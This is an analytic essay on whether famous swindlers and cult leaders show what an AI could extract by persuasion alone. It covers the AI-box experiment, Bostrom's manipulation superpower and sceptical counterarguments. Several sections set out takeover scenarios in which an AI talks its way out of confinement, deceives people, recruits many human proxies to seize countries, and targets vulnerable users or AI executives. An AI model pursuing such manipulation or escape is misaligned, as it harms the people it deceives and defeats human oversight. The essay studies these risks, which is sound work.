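# What frauds and cults show about how much persuasion alone can extract, and what this implies for AI

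## What the cases are and why they enter the debate about AI

Swindlers and cult leaders get money and obedience largely by talking to people, and a few have gotten a great deal of both. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) cite such people as evidence about machines that do not exist yet. The cases range from investment fraud to mass death, and three of them cover most of that range.

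Bernard Madoff, a New York investment manager, ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with the deposits of later ones and calls the payments profit. When he confessed in December 2008, his clients' account statements showed about 65 billion dollars, most of it invented.

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos, a Californian company that claimed to run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood, and she raised more than 700 million dollars for it. The technology did not work as she described it, and in January 2022 a jury convicted her of defrauding investors.

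Jim Jones led the Peoples Temple, an American church that moved about a thousand members to Jonestown, a settlement in the jungle of Guyana. On 18 November 1978, more than 900 people died there, nearly all from cyanide, after Jones called for a collective suicide.

Frauds and cults enter the debate about AI because they are possible evidence of whether a very capable system could gain resources just by talking to people, even if it had no body, no money and no legal standing to open a bank account or own a building. This matters because, according to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), until robots are as dexterous and as common as people, a rogue AI would need humans to act for it in the physical world and would depend on human industry for its energy and hardware. A swindler is in a faintly similar position because he has to get other people to hand over their money,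 although Madoff also had a body, an office and a well-known firm. Some writers conclude that an AI could at least match what the swindlers did, and others that the swindlers depended on circumstances that talk does not supply.

### The AI-box games and Bostrom's superpower

The question goes back at least to 2002, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, argued with people who wanted to keep a dangerous AI in sealed hardware, with one text channel to its programmers. He replied that a mind faster and better than ours could probably "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". He offered a game, the AI-box experiment, to anyone who could not imagine giving in. Yudkowsky would play the AI and the doubter would play the gatekeeper, and they would type to each other in private for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper held out, Yudkowsky would pay him a small sum. He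 played Nathan Russell for 10 dollars in March 2002 and David McFadzean for 20 dollars that July.

Yudkowsky wrote down a full set of rules only after the second game, though he says he followed the AI player's rules in both. The AI player may lie freely, but he may not offer the gatekeeper real money or send real people to intimidate him. The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including flat refusal, as long as he keeps talking. A release counts only if the gatekeeper grants it knowingly.

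Yudkowsky won both games. A wiki article, *AI-box experiment*, quotes him as saying that he played three more for higher stakes, winning the first and losing the next two. A tally on a personal website, *AI-Box Experiment*, also gives him three wins in five. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a later player reports losing under much the same rules. Yudkowsky's essay *Shut up and do the impossible* describes the experiment as something that had looked impossible but that he did anyway.

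This is thin evidence, and Yudkowsky calls it "strictly anecdotal". The rules forbid either player to reveal what passed between them unless both agree, so outsiders cannot check how he did it. A gatekeeper who gave in during 2002 lost only ten or twenty dollars. The man who lost the first of the higher-stakes games later said that he had intended not to care about the money, because he wanted to see the methods, and that he doubted Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real outside motive to win. Yudkowsky's two later defeats fit that doubt, though two games cannot establish much. Still, the experiment comes closer than any famous fraud to isolating talk from everything else, which is presumably why people keep returning to it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) repeats the line about the text-only terminal almost word for word when it describes the view that a superintelligence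 beyond human control would end human life.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, developed the idea more systematically in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He describes six "superpowers" that would help a machine far more intelligent than any human take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary on the forum LessWrong, lists them as intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Social manipulation covers modelling people's psychology and persuading them. Bostrom says an AI could use it to recruit human helpers, to get past its gatekeepers if it is confined, and to persuade states or organisations to adopt some course of action.

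Bostrom counts a system as having this power only if its skill is high compared with that of other agents, including the people it wants to influence. (The LessWrong summary says that for all six powers the system must substantially exceed the rest of civilisation combined, but the book sets that stricter bar for only three.) Bostrom describes what such a skill would be good for and thinks it plausible that a superintelligence would have it, but this is not a finding about any existing machine. The same summary quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts the wider premise that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. In Davis's paraphrase, Bostrom expects a supercomputer to be to a man as a man is to a mouse (the book says a beetle or a worm). Davis asks what follows if the machine is to us only as an elephant is to a mouse.

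### Persuasion alone

Bostrom retells a scenario of Yudkowsky's to show how little outside help an AI might need. In it, a machine emails DNA designs to commercial laboratories, then finds one person on the internet who can be "paid, blackmailed, or fooled" into mixing the vials that come back. Which method it uses hardly matters to the takeover story, but it matters a great deal to the question of how much talk can achieve, because payment needs money, blackmail needs a threat, and only fooling can be done with words alone.

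Persuasion alone means getting people to believe or act through communication, truthful or deceptive, without force, threats or payment. The literature often uses "persuasion" more loosely. *Artificial Influence* (2023) defines AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs. It also reports, citing work published in 1953 by the psychologist Carl Hovland and colleagues, that a speaker's ability to offer incentives such as money helps make persuasion effective. Incentives surely do help, but they have to be excluded to find out what talk does without them. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) makes nearly the right distinction, classing personalised persuasion and media campaigns as soft power, and violence, threats of violence and threats of economic coercion as hard power.

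Deception counts as persuasion, because a lie is a form of communication and an AI could tell one. A definition that excluded lies would also exclude Madoff's fraud.

One can apply the definition to a real case by asking whether the target would have complied without force, threats, real payment or other people's endorsement. Endorsement is on the list because it can give a persuader borrowed credibility, the trust he gains when respected people or institutions appear to vouch for him. If the target would not have complied without that trust, the persuader's own words were only part of the cause.

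Suppose a stranger stops Anna outside a railway station and tells her that his daughter needs an operation. Anna gives him 1,000 dollars, but he has no daughter. She has lost the money to persuasion alone, since she gave it only because of what he said.

Suppose he also mentions, in passing, that he knows which school Anna's son goes to. If she would have walked away from the sad story alone but pays because he mentioned the school, then he got her money by threatening her, however politely he did it.

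Suppose instead that the stranger offers her an investment. He takes 100 dollars from her on Monday, brings back 200 on Tuesday, and on Wednesday she gives him 1,000. The 200 dollars was a real payment, and if she would not have given him the 1,000 without it, he fails the test. If he had only promised to double her money, he would have passed, because the promise would have been just another lie. The distinction matters because early investors in Ponzi schemes do receive real money.

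In the last version, Anna hesitates and calls her bank, where the manager tells her that the stranger is an old client of excellent standing. The stranger's talk alone had only led her to call, and she pays because the manager vouched for him.

The test is what would have happened without the threat or reference, so its mere presence does not settle the question. Anna might have paid anyway. With many targets, the effect can be estimated by comparing groups. If the stranger tells his story to 100 people and two pay him 1,000 dollars each, he has made 2,000 dollars by persuasion alone. If he tells the same story to 100 similar people with the bank's backing and 20 pay, he makes 20,000 dollars, of which 18,000 depended on the reference as well as the story. Real swindlers do not run this comparison, which is one reason people disagree about how much of a given fraud was persuasion alone.

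Some cases are hard to classify. A bluffed threat is only words, but it belongs with threats because the target gives in out of fear of harm, without being won over. A forged bank letter counts as persuasion because no banker has endorsed anyone and the letter is a lie, but it works only because people already trust banks.

The distinction also applies to some examples in the literature on AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests that a rogue AI could persuade a dictator to further its goals "in exchange for technological or political advantages". If the AI delivers the advantages, it is buying the dictator's help. That may be as dangerous as persuasion, perhaps more so, but the AI needs something real to offer, and a swindler's success with empty promises is poor evidence that the AI would have it.

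### Lower bounds, ceilings and superpersuasion

A lower bound is a result known to be possible because someone has achieved it. In this sense, *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025) treats human-level skill at manipulation as a lower bound for advanced AI, then adds the machine's advantages in speed, scale and coordination. Such a bound holds only for the conditions under which someone reached it. Anna's telephone call shows what a man with an obliging bank manager can get out of her, but not what he could have got without the manager. The same caution applies when the sum is in the billions.

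A ceiling is a level that no persuader could exceed. It is easy to confuse with the highest level observed so far, but the largest fraud on record does not show whether a larger one is possible. Establishing a ceiling requires a reason why more skill would stop helping, for instance that the remaining targets will not listen to anybody.

Superpersuasion is persuasive ability clearly beyond that of the most persuasive humans. It does not require the power to convince anyone of anything, although people sometimes argue as if it did. Others use the word to include blackmail, bribery and drugs, so people can disagree about superpersuasion for a long time before noticing that some of them mean only talk.

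Beating an average person proves little when the comparison is with the best humans, so researchers have to find the best. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes a tournament in which 1,154 British crowd workers held 9,475 conversations, trying to persuade a separate pool of 2,634 people. The strongest performers in each round advanced, and the most persuasive then received large cash incentives and time to prepare. The researchers measured how many percentage points average agreement with a position moved, compared with people who had only chatted with an AI about something neutral. The AI persuaders did better than the human experts. Whether that is superpersuasion depends on how strictly one reads "clearly" and on what the persuasion is meant to achieve. People in the study gave up nothing by telling a researcher that they agreed a little more with some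 policy, whereas Madoff's clients gave up their savings.

### Three measures of success

The simplest measure is the money taken, because its unit is clear. The amount can still be overstated, since the balances printed on a fraud's statements can be far larger than the cash its victims paid in.

Depth of obedience is how much a person will do, or give up, at the persuader's word. It ranges from signing a form to leaving one's family to dying. Duration also matters, because a person can appear persuaded without any lasting change in behaviour, as *Artificial Influence* notes. A persuader can extract a great deal of money without gaining much obedience. Madoff's clients trusted him with their fortunes, but they did not take orders from him and would not have left their homes to follow him.

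The last measure is power over people who were never persuaded. If a lobbyist talks a mayor into closing a bridge, thousands of drivers have to take a longer route, though he didn't convince any of them. An AI that wanted control of a country or the world would need this kind of power, because most people would never have spoken to it or would have said no. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes an AI that uses its influence over people in this way, shaping world politics to get more data centres and less regulation of AI. The extreme case is an AI that persuades a dictator and so gains the use of an army it has never talked to. But the soldiers' reasons for obeying the dictator were in place before the AI spoke to him, and they may stop obeying if his orders become strange enough.

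## The argument that the cases show what an AI could at least match

Some writers treat the most successful swindlers and cult leaders as a floor for what a capable AI could do. Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *AI #92*, an issue of his weekly newsletter on AI, calls the best human persuaders an "existence proof". In other words, what they achieved is a lower bound. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

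- Some people have gained fortunes or total devotion by talking.
- Nothing in their method needs a human body.
- An AI can equal their skill.
- So an AI can gain at least as much as they did.

The conclusion is fairly modest, since it would hold even if an AI were no more persuasive than Madoff or Jones and could not win over everybody. Most people who hold this view believe a good deal more than that, but even this would be worrying, because a machine as persuasive as the best swindler could hold thousands of conversations at once.

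The premise about bodies is open to doubt because people react to who is speaking as well as to the words. A commenter under the essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* points out that the same words have different effects coming from a large, frightening man, a small child or an AI. He adds that Charles Manson, whose followers committed a series of murders in 1969, used drugs and power games on them in ways that no list of arguments captures. Another commenter replies that AI systems can already produce images, video and sound, and could also persuade a charismatic person to help. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar point in *The Three AI Pills*, saying that in the worst case the AI tells a human what to say through an earpiece. If a body is necessary, then, the AI needs a person to act for it, and this still counts as persuasion alone as long as the AI talks the person into helping and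 doesn't pay him.

On whether an AI could match human skill at persuasion, Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, reports four experiments in which AI systems out-persuaded expert humans in text. *Superintelligence 8* mentions a less direct route, in which an AI good at AI research builds its own social skills. A commenter under *The Three AI Pills* doubts that training will get much further, because developers would need a scalable way to measure how persuasive a given reply was, and nobody has one. This is a serious problem for persuasion in general but less so for fraud, where success can be measured by the money victims send, though an AI would have to wait for the money and might get caught collecting it.

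### Why a record is not a ceiling

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist could imagine an AI becoming another L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, but not a "super-Hubbard" who would win over people not inclined to join cults. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied to him. The comments under *AI #92* reproduce their exchange without a date.

Alexander puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the most extreme level observed is the most extreme level possible. He says Socrates might have thought nothing could be colder than about 40°F (4°C), since Athens probably never got colder than that. (Athens does occasionally freeze, which if anything supports Alexander's point.) Absolute zero is about 500 Fahrenheit degrees lower, and physicists had good experimental and theoretical reasons for placing it there. Alexander allows that the best manipulator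 we know of might happen to be as good as a manipulator can be, but he has seen no evidence for this, so he assumes it is false.

The statistics support him. The largest value in a sample can be far below the largest possible one. If the hundred most recent swindlers and the next hundred come from the same population, the biggest fraud of the two hundred is equally likely to fall in either group, so the chance that the next hundred will break the record is one half. More generally, if *n* people have tried and *m* more will try, the chance of a new record is *m*/(*n* + *m*), whatever the distribution looks like (leaving ties aside). With ten cases on record and ninety still to come, it is 90%. The formula does not show how far a new record would exceed the old one.

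The largest cases in a sample can hint at a ceiling. If the ten largest frauds had each taken between 9 and 10 billion dollars, one would suspect a limit near 10 billion. There would be no such sign if the largest had taken 10 billion, the second 5 billion and the third 3 billion. Even clear bunching might reflect only a limit on human persuaders. The best weightlifters lift similar weights because of what muscle and bone can bear, but that limit doesn't apply to a forklift. If the bunching came from the listeners, for example because they had run out of money or stopped answering the telephone, a more persuasive AI would face the same limit.

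So Alexander is right that the record doesn't set an upper limit, but it doesn't follow that persuasion can go much further, or that an AI could take it there. Socrates would have been wrong to call 40 degrees the lowest possible temperature, but he also had no way to make anything much colder. The premises at the start of this section support the claim that an AI could match the best humans, but the claim that it could far exceed them needs separate evidence.

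Alexander also suggests that the list of cult leaders leaves out the people who did best. Hubbard may mark only the point at which we stop saying "cult leader", because we call someone who does much better a dictator or a prophet. Alexander ranks Hitler above Hubbard. Hitler joined a party of 55 members and, in Alexander's telling, was dictator of Germany about ten years later (it was a little over thirteen). Alexander describes people who hated Hitler, went to a speech or two out of curiosity and ended up pledging their lives to him. He grants that Hitler exploited existing racism and discontent, but replies that those have existed everywhere and there has been only one Hitler.

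Alexander puts Mohammed above Hitler, though he says he is not calling Mohammed evil or manipulative. Mohammed was a merchant who started by converting his family and friends. After his opponents forced him out of his city, he won over another, came back with an army and ruled Arabia by the time he died. Alexander concludes that "the level above Mohammed is the one we should be worried about."

The point about labels is good, and it would hold even if Alexander had the order of the three men wrong. The ranking itself is weaker evidence. It is based on followers and territory, and both men had armies, so it doesn't show how far either rose by persuasion. The remark that there has been only one Hitler doesn't settle this, because a rare result may come from a rare talent or from a rare combination of circumstances.

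### What an AI could add to the best persuaders

In *AI #92*, Mowshowitz argues that an AI could exceed the human record by imitating the best human persuaders and adding further advantages. It would read every signal its target gives off, take as long as it needed to think, draw on a vast store of knowledge and never make a stupid or emotional tactical mistake. It could also run a Monte Carlo tree search of the conversation against simulated humans. Game-playing programs use this method to choose a move by playing out many possible continuations and preferring the moves that tend to end well. In a conversation, the AI would try several possible sentences on a model of the listener, follow each through a few rounds of reply, and say only the one that worked best.

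Most items on the list need little defence, because they describe things that computers already do better than people or that would plainly help a salesman. The tree search is more doubtful. A program that plays Go knows the rules exactly, whereas a simulated Anna may agree to things the real Anna would reject, and the search would then find the sentences that best exploit the simulation's errors. A commenter under *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests a cruder method that avoids some of this problem: sorting people into groups and recording which arguments work on each. An AI could do this without modelling any individual, because it could have the great many conversations the method requires.

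Mowshowitz doesn't say when AI will become this persuasive. He considers it a valid question how far its other abilities must advance first, and insists only that some level would be enough. In *The Three AI Pills* he accuses his opponents of confusing the claim that persuasion has some upper bound with the claim that humans are near it. He also objects to their requirement that an AI persuade everyone in one attempt, using only text and with no prior contact. No human persuader has to meet that standard, and an AI that needed a social setting could find one.

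A commenter under the same essay makes what he calls the convex hull argument. He says that no single salesman, politician or cult leader, however effective, works on most people, but most people are susceptible to at least one of them. He argues that an AI that could imitate all of them, and blends of them, would therefore have something that works on most people most of the time. The name comes from geometry, where the convex hull of a set of points is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. Here the points are the persuaders, and the rest of the shape represents blends of them.

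How much this adds depends on whether different persuaders win different people. If twenty persuaders can each persuade 5% of the population, and no two of them appeal to the same person, an AI that imitates all twenty can persuade everyone. If each person's response to one persuader is independent of their response to the others, the AI can persuade about 64% of people (1 − 0.95²⁰). If all twenty appeal to the same credulous 5%, the AI can persuade no more people than any one of them could. The claim that most people are susceptible to someone therefore needs data, which the commenter doesn't give. A study could test it by exposing one group of people to several very different persuaders and checking whether the same members give in each time.

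The AI would also have to choose the right approach for each person, preferably before a wrong one made that person suspicious. A commenter under *My Brush with Superhuman Persuasion* thinks this will be easy, since an AI can find out people's deepest secrets, fears and desires and work out what will make them give in. Knowing people's desires would certainly help an AI persuade them, but knowing their secrets would help it blackmail them, and what blackmail extracts is not evidence of what persuasion alone can extract.

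Some writers think an AI would have the advantage especially in religion. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that he expected superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence. The economist Alex Tabarrok, quoting him in Marginal Revolution's *AI Worship* (2023), called this "clearly true" and predicted religions led by AI. They would begin as apps that let people talk to Jesus or Ram, and the AIs would then draw new doctrines from old texts and out-debate the clergy. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* adds that it is far easier to win people over to a god who answers prayers than to one who doesn't. An AI could talk to each of its followers every night, which Hubbard could not. But the claim that people would follow such religions is still a prediction, and Tabarrok presents it as one.

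### Backing several people and keeping the winners

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* grew out of a conversation with a friend who thought the market for power is mostly efficient. He meant that people notice new tricks and push back, so easy routes to power do not stay open for long. The essayist replied that if historical figures could gain great power, so could a superintelligence. The AI would recruit people as proxies, ideally many of them, and advise each on how to seize control of a country. The essayist expects an AI to have faster routes, but considers this one known to be possible because humans have done it.

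The proxies have the bodies, passports and bank accounts that the AI lacks. According to the essay, a dictator also has enough power for the AI's purposes, because twentieth-century dictators could order whole industries and weapons to be built, as Stalin did with the atomic bomb.

The portfolio is mainly an answer to the objection that dictators were lucky. If luck decides which ambitious men succeed, the AI can back many of them as proxies and double its support for those who make progress. On paper, if each proxy independently has a one in a thousand chance of success, a hundred proxies give about a 10% chance that at least one succeeds, and a thousand give 63%. The AI therefore does not have to be much better than a good human adviser at any single attempt, which explains the "slightly" in the title.

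The argument is weakest where it assumes that the proxies are independent. Proxies in one country compete for the same office and wait for the same crisis, and if the police discover who is behind one of them, they will look for the rest. Spreading the proxies over many countries would reduce the competition but do less to stop one discovery from leading to others.

The essay also argues that luck cannot be the whole story, because explicit and ruthless political ambition is rare among people in general but much more common among dictators. This shows that ambition helps, but not that it reliably leads to power, just as buying lottery tickets is not a reliable way to get rich even though every winner bought one. The essay grants that most people with such ambitions fail.

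To show that an AI could find proxies, the essay cites people with "AI psychosis", a loose term for delusions that develop in long conversations with chatbots. Some of these people have wrecked their lives for no gain. The essay also names the heads of AI companies as obvious targets, since converting one of them would give the AI access to a firm's models and its hundreds of millions of users. One commenter finds the general picture plausible but doubts that the most useful recruits are easy to get. He thinks an AI seeking power would want engineers and security experts, and he has seen few such people fall in love with a chatbot. Still, he thinks five slightly above-average people with different skills would be formidable if they trusted each other completely because they all trusted the same AI.

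### Which premise carries the most weight

People who reject the argument often attack the premise of equal skill. That premise may be false of today's systems in some settings, such as a friendship that lasts for years, but it is the one that progress in AI is most likely to make true. The argument depends more on the premise that the fortunes and the devotion came from talking, because equal skill at talking would bring equal gains only if that skill produced the gains in the first place. If Madoff's clients gave him their money largely because of his standing on Wall Street, an AI with his manner but no standing would get much less.

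Lenin is an awkward example in the essay on proxies because, by the essay's own account, he failed for years until war gave him an opportunity. He was presumably about as persuasive before the war as after it began, so something else must explain the difference in what he achieved. The essay replies that an AI could also wait for years, and that a good deal of Leninism is advice on how to make a stable society unstable. Mowshowitz similarly thinks it a mistake to assume that a highly capable AI could not engineer favourable circumstances for itself. These replies are reasonable, but they change the argument from the claim that an AI could do what a known person did by talking. They add that it could also create or wait for the conditions he happened to find, and the historical cases do not show that this is possible.

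Evidence from the cases could refute the premise that talking alone produced these results. Court records might show that investors joined only after they had seen real payouts or after someone they trusted had vouched for the scheme. Cult survivors might testify that they stayed because of armed guards. Comparing successful swindlers with failed ones would provide even better evidence. If hundreds of equally smooth talkers made the same pitch as Madoff and got nowhere, smoothness would not explain the billions he took. This comparison is hard to make because nobody keeps a register of failed swindlers.

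The argument is compatible with most people resisting persuasion and with persuasion having a limit, so showing either would not refute it. Evidence that circumstances mattered might still leave a weaker lower bound, that an AI with both Madoff's skill and his standing could take what he took. The remaining question would then be whether an AI could gain that standing through persuasion.

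## The argument that persuasion is near its limit or depends on circumstances

Sceptics have two reasons for thinking we can learn little about AI from famous swindlers and cult leaders. Some believe the best human persuaders are already about as good as a persuader can be, so an AI could be only slightly better. Others believe the great frauds and cults resulted more from unusual situations than from the persuaders' skill.

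Suppose the stranger tells Anna that his daughter needs an operation, and she gives him money. If persuasion is near its limit, no better story would have got much more out of her or the other people at the station. But the story hardly mattered if persuasion depends on circumstances, because Anna's own son had been in hospital that month and she would have paid almost anyone who asked. People often hold both views, but the second weakens the evidence for the first. If Hubbard and Madoff owed most of their success to circumstances, that success doesn't show that they were exceptionally persuasive, and we can't use it to judge how much more persuasive someone could be.

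### How high the limit might be

It helps to know which limit a sceptic has in mind. A forum post on levels of superpersuasion, which its author wrote in a single day, describes five levels of ability:

1. Subhuman: less persuasive than a reasonably good salesman or someone in your own life.
2. Ordinary human: about as persuasive as the best salesman at the local car dealership.
3. Charismatic leader: about as persuasive as anyone in history, and able to make people devote their lives to a cause they did not have before.
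4. Hypnotic: able to achieve much more than the most persuasive humans, either by giving each of a great many people a charismatic leader fitted to them, or by methods that seem incomprehensible.
5. Arbitrary control: able to make a person do anything their body is capable of.

The author would be surprised if any hypnotic persuasion beyond the first kind were possible. This view still allows for an AI that could persuade every citizen individually with the skill of Steve Jobs.

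The economist Bryan Caplan, whom the post quotes, is confident that no intelligence could find ten words that would make him kill himself. "Words don't work that way," he says. The post's author is inclined to agree, and points out that even a far superhuman chess program would lose to a mediocre player if it could use only half its pieces. Caplan is probably right about the ten words, but his example is evidence only against something close to the fifth level. Cult leaders work on their followers for months or years, and an AI that was only as persuasive as they are could take just as long.

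nostalgebraist's doubt that a "super-Hubbard" could win over people not inclined to join cults concerns a lower level and is harder to dismiss, because there is a plausible reason for it. If a cult appeals to people who are already looking for something like it, everyone else will stop listening before the leader's skill can make a difference, and a better Hubbard would win much the same people as Hubbard did.

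Hypnosis and selling seem to follow this pattern. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, an AI safety researcher, argues that hypnosis works mostly because people want the hypnotist to persuade them. He says that salesmen need some skill, but that above a fairly low bar, the best predictors of success are finding the right audience and making many attempts.

Alexander's reply that past results don't set an upper limit does not explain how anyone would reach people who are uninterested. A better reply is that people's interest changes. Someone who would laugh at a cult today may be lonely enough to listen after a divorce, and an AI that talks to him every day will be there when that happens. Gietelink Oldenziel's observation about salesmen also helps the other side more than intended, because a computer can easily find the right audience and make many attempts.

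### The prediction of Narayanan and Kapoor

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest, even though they expect it to become far more capable than it is now. They make the same prediction about forecasting elections and other geopolitical events. They think both tasks have a high "irreducible error", which is the error that remains even with the best possible method because the outcome is partly random, and that humans are already close to it. For example, nobody can predict a fair coin toss correctly more than half the time on average, however intelligent they are.

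Narayanan and Kapoor complain that tests of AI persuasion often fail to show whether people will act against their self-interest, because the subjects have little or nothing to lose. In their example, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, some subjects only had to say whether they believed a claim after a conversation, while others were asked for small sacrifices, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity anyway, so a test like this shows little about whether an AI could talk someone into a dangerous act. The complaint is fair, and they note that the paper acknowledges the problem.

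The prediction is less exact than it looks, though, because Narayanan and Kapoor say it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience. Patience may not be minor in persuasion. If an AI got a man to hand over his savings by talking to him kindly every evening for three years, which no trained human would have time to do, it isn't obvious whether Narayanan and Kapoor would count that as a refutation.

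Their reason also suits forecasting better than persuasion, because a forecaster only predicts the election, while a persuader tries to change the result. Nobody can reliably predict a single roll of a loaded die, but this does not limit how heavily someone can load it. Similarly, it may be impossible to know whether Anna will pay, but still possible to raise the share of people like her who pay from 2% to 10%. Showing that humans are near the limit would require evidence about that share, for instance that it stops rising however much the persuader's skill improves.

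Gietelink Oldenziel makes a related argument that does not depend on prediction, which is that fields differ in how far skill can go. In noughts and crosses, a careful child can learn to play perfectly and no intelligence can do better, while in chess or mathematics a tiny group dominates everybody else. He thinks high ceilings are rare and mostly occur where the rules are clear, success is easy to measure and there is little noise. Persuasion has none of these features, and the people being persuaded resist. This makes it plausible that persuaders learn slowly, but the ceiling could still be high. A person may learn little from a few thousand serious conversations because each one is noisy, but an AI with a few hundred million could average much of the noise away.

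In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Alexander and others who expect AI to advance very fast reply directly to Narayanan and Kapoor. They accept that some error is irreducible but see no reason to place the limit at the human level, since larger populations and better methods keep improving the best human performance. They suggest that someone looking for the limit of forecasting in 1980 would have pointed to professional pundits, in 2010 to individual "superforecasters" who beat the pundits, and in 2020 to teams of superforecasters.

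The AI Futures Project says it feels the same way about persuasion, and asks whether someone who had seen only his native village could have predicted Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan. This half of its reply is weaker than the half about forecasting. Forecasters' scores show that they have improved, but nobody has scored persuaders over the centuries, and Reagan may have been no better at persuasion than the best speaker in ancient Athens. The project also argues that humans are unlikely to be at the maximum of forecasting ability because they did not evolve to win forecasting contests. That argument works less well for persuasion, because our ancestors gained a good deal by persuading one another and lost a good deal by believing the wrong people.

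*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 response, goes further and says the prediction about persuasion is "already being falsified". It cites an experiment in which a language model with personal information about its opponents beat humans in most debates, and suicides that people have linked to chatbots. The debates do not answer the complaint about self-interest, because people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate. The suicides are acts against self-interest, but a few deaths among a great many users do not show that the chatbots caused them or that a trained human would have had less effect. Clark reports that training humans does not close their gap with AI, which counts against the prediction to the extent that the listeners had something to lose.

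Kapoor and Narayanan still defend their general view. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they distinguish their argument that AI will change the labour market slowly from their argument about misuse, and note that an attacker can do harm with AI before organisations adopt it. So could a manipulator. The slow spread of AI through the economy that they expect would therefore offer little protection against persuasion, and the prediction about human limits has to be justified separately.

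### Vigilant listeners

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that humans are not gullible, because communication could not have lasted if it usually harmed listeners. People therefore evolved to check what they hear against what they already believe, and to consider who is speaking and what the speaker stands to gain. He calls this "open vigilance" because it also lets people accept good arguments and reliable sources. On his account, most attempts at mass persuasion fail, and a demagogue who seems to sway a crowd is mostly telling it what it already wanted to hear.

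One study Mercier relies on is *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman. They pooled 40 field experiments on American campaigns and ran nine more. Such experiments compare voters contacted by a campaign with a similar group left alone, looking at how they intend to vote or say they voted. The average effect on the choice of candidate in general elections was zero, in both the old experiments and the new ones. Campaigns did move people when they made contact long before election day and researchers measured the effect immediately, but the effect faded. Campaigns also had some success when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in finding persuadable voters.

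This is strong evidence about election campaigns but weaker evidence about fraud, because a swindler does not need to persuade the average person. If he writes to 100,000 people and ten of them send him a million dollars each, he makes 10 million dollars by persuading 0.01% of his audience. An effect that small would be indistinguishable from zero in an experiment of the kind that Kalla and Broockman pooled. Unlike Anna, who heard only from the stranger, voters also hear from a campaign's opponents, and most American voters have a party to guide them.

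An AI can also persuade vigilant people. Stafford's *Language models are persuasive* describes an experiment during the 2024 American presidential campaign in which models shifted voters' attitudes slightly, mostly through civility, evidence and facts. The researchers had instructed the models to argue respectfully, so these methods are not surprising. Mercier would expect people who are open to good arguments to respond to them. But a dishonest AI could invent its evidence, and listeners who had sensibly learned to ask for evidence might then believe it. If Mercier is right, successful swindlers satisfy people's vigilance rather than overpower it, for example with a respected reference or a run of plausible results.

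### Leaders who rose once

The other claim, that success depends on circumstances, could be true even if persuasive skill had no limit. Gietelink Oldenziel argues that famous politicians rose to power only once or twice, and that we have no good examples of someone doing it repeatedly in different political environments. If charisma were a general skill, a great persuader should be able to move to another country and rise again. None seems to have done so, so he prefers to explain these politicians' success as a matter of being the right person at the right time.

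Gietelink Oldenziel's observation that dictators do not repeat their rise to power supports the view that a rare opportunity is necessary, but it does not show that skill is unimportant once the opportunity comes. Suppose 10,000 ambitious men each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of rising to power through luck alone. About ten will succeed, and if all 10,000 had a second, independent chance, we would expect only 0.01 of them to succeed twice. But suppose instead that ten of the men are brilliant and always succeed when a national crisis gives them an opening, and that such a crisis comes once in a lifetime. Nobody would succeed twice in that case either. Dictators also have little reason to emigrate and start again, so the test that Gietelink Oldenziel wants hardly ever takes place.

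His argument also has partial exceptions. In the discussion of it, someone cites Lyndon Johnson as a politician of extraordinary talent, and Johnson did come to dominate the Senate before he was president. Hubbard founded Scientology soon after his earlier movement, Dianetics, had gone bankrupt, though he drew on much the same audience.

Hitler's speeches, which Alexander cited as evidence of uncanny skill, offer a more direct test. In *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, Peter Selb and Simon Munzert (2018) compared how the Nazi vote changed in places where Hitler spoke before five national elections with how it changed in similar places he did not visit. They found that his speeches made a negligible difference, except in the presidential runoff of 1932, which followed a very short and one-sided campaign. This is evidence against the view that his speeches won Germany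 over. It does not rule out that they persuaded people across the country through newspapers, or that Hitler was very persuasive in private with the politicians who made him chancellor.

### Willing targets and channels of distribution

The post on levels of superpersuasion similarly attributes most of the mystic Rasputin's great influence over the last Russian tsar and his wife to their vulnerability. They believed he could heal their son, who had haemophilia. The tsarina was foreign-born and isolated, and the tsar was weak. Less pliable people saw what was happening and murdered Rasputin.

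The best reply is that Rasputin met the tsarina by luck, whereas an AI could search for people like her. Suppose one person in 100,000 is as open to persuasion as she was. Someone who gets to know 1,000 people in his life has about a 1% chance of meeting one. A system that talks to 100 million people talks to about 1,000 of them. The reply has limits, because very few of those 1,000 people will have power like the tsarina's, and those who do will have relatives and officials who notice a new adviser.

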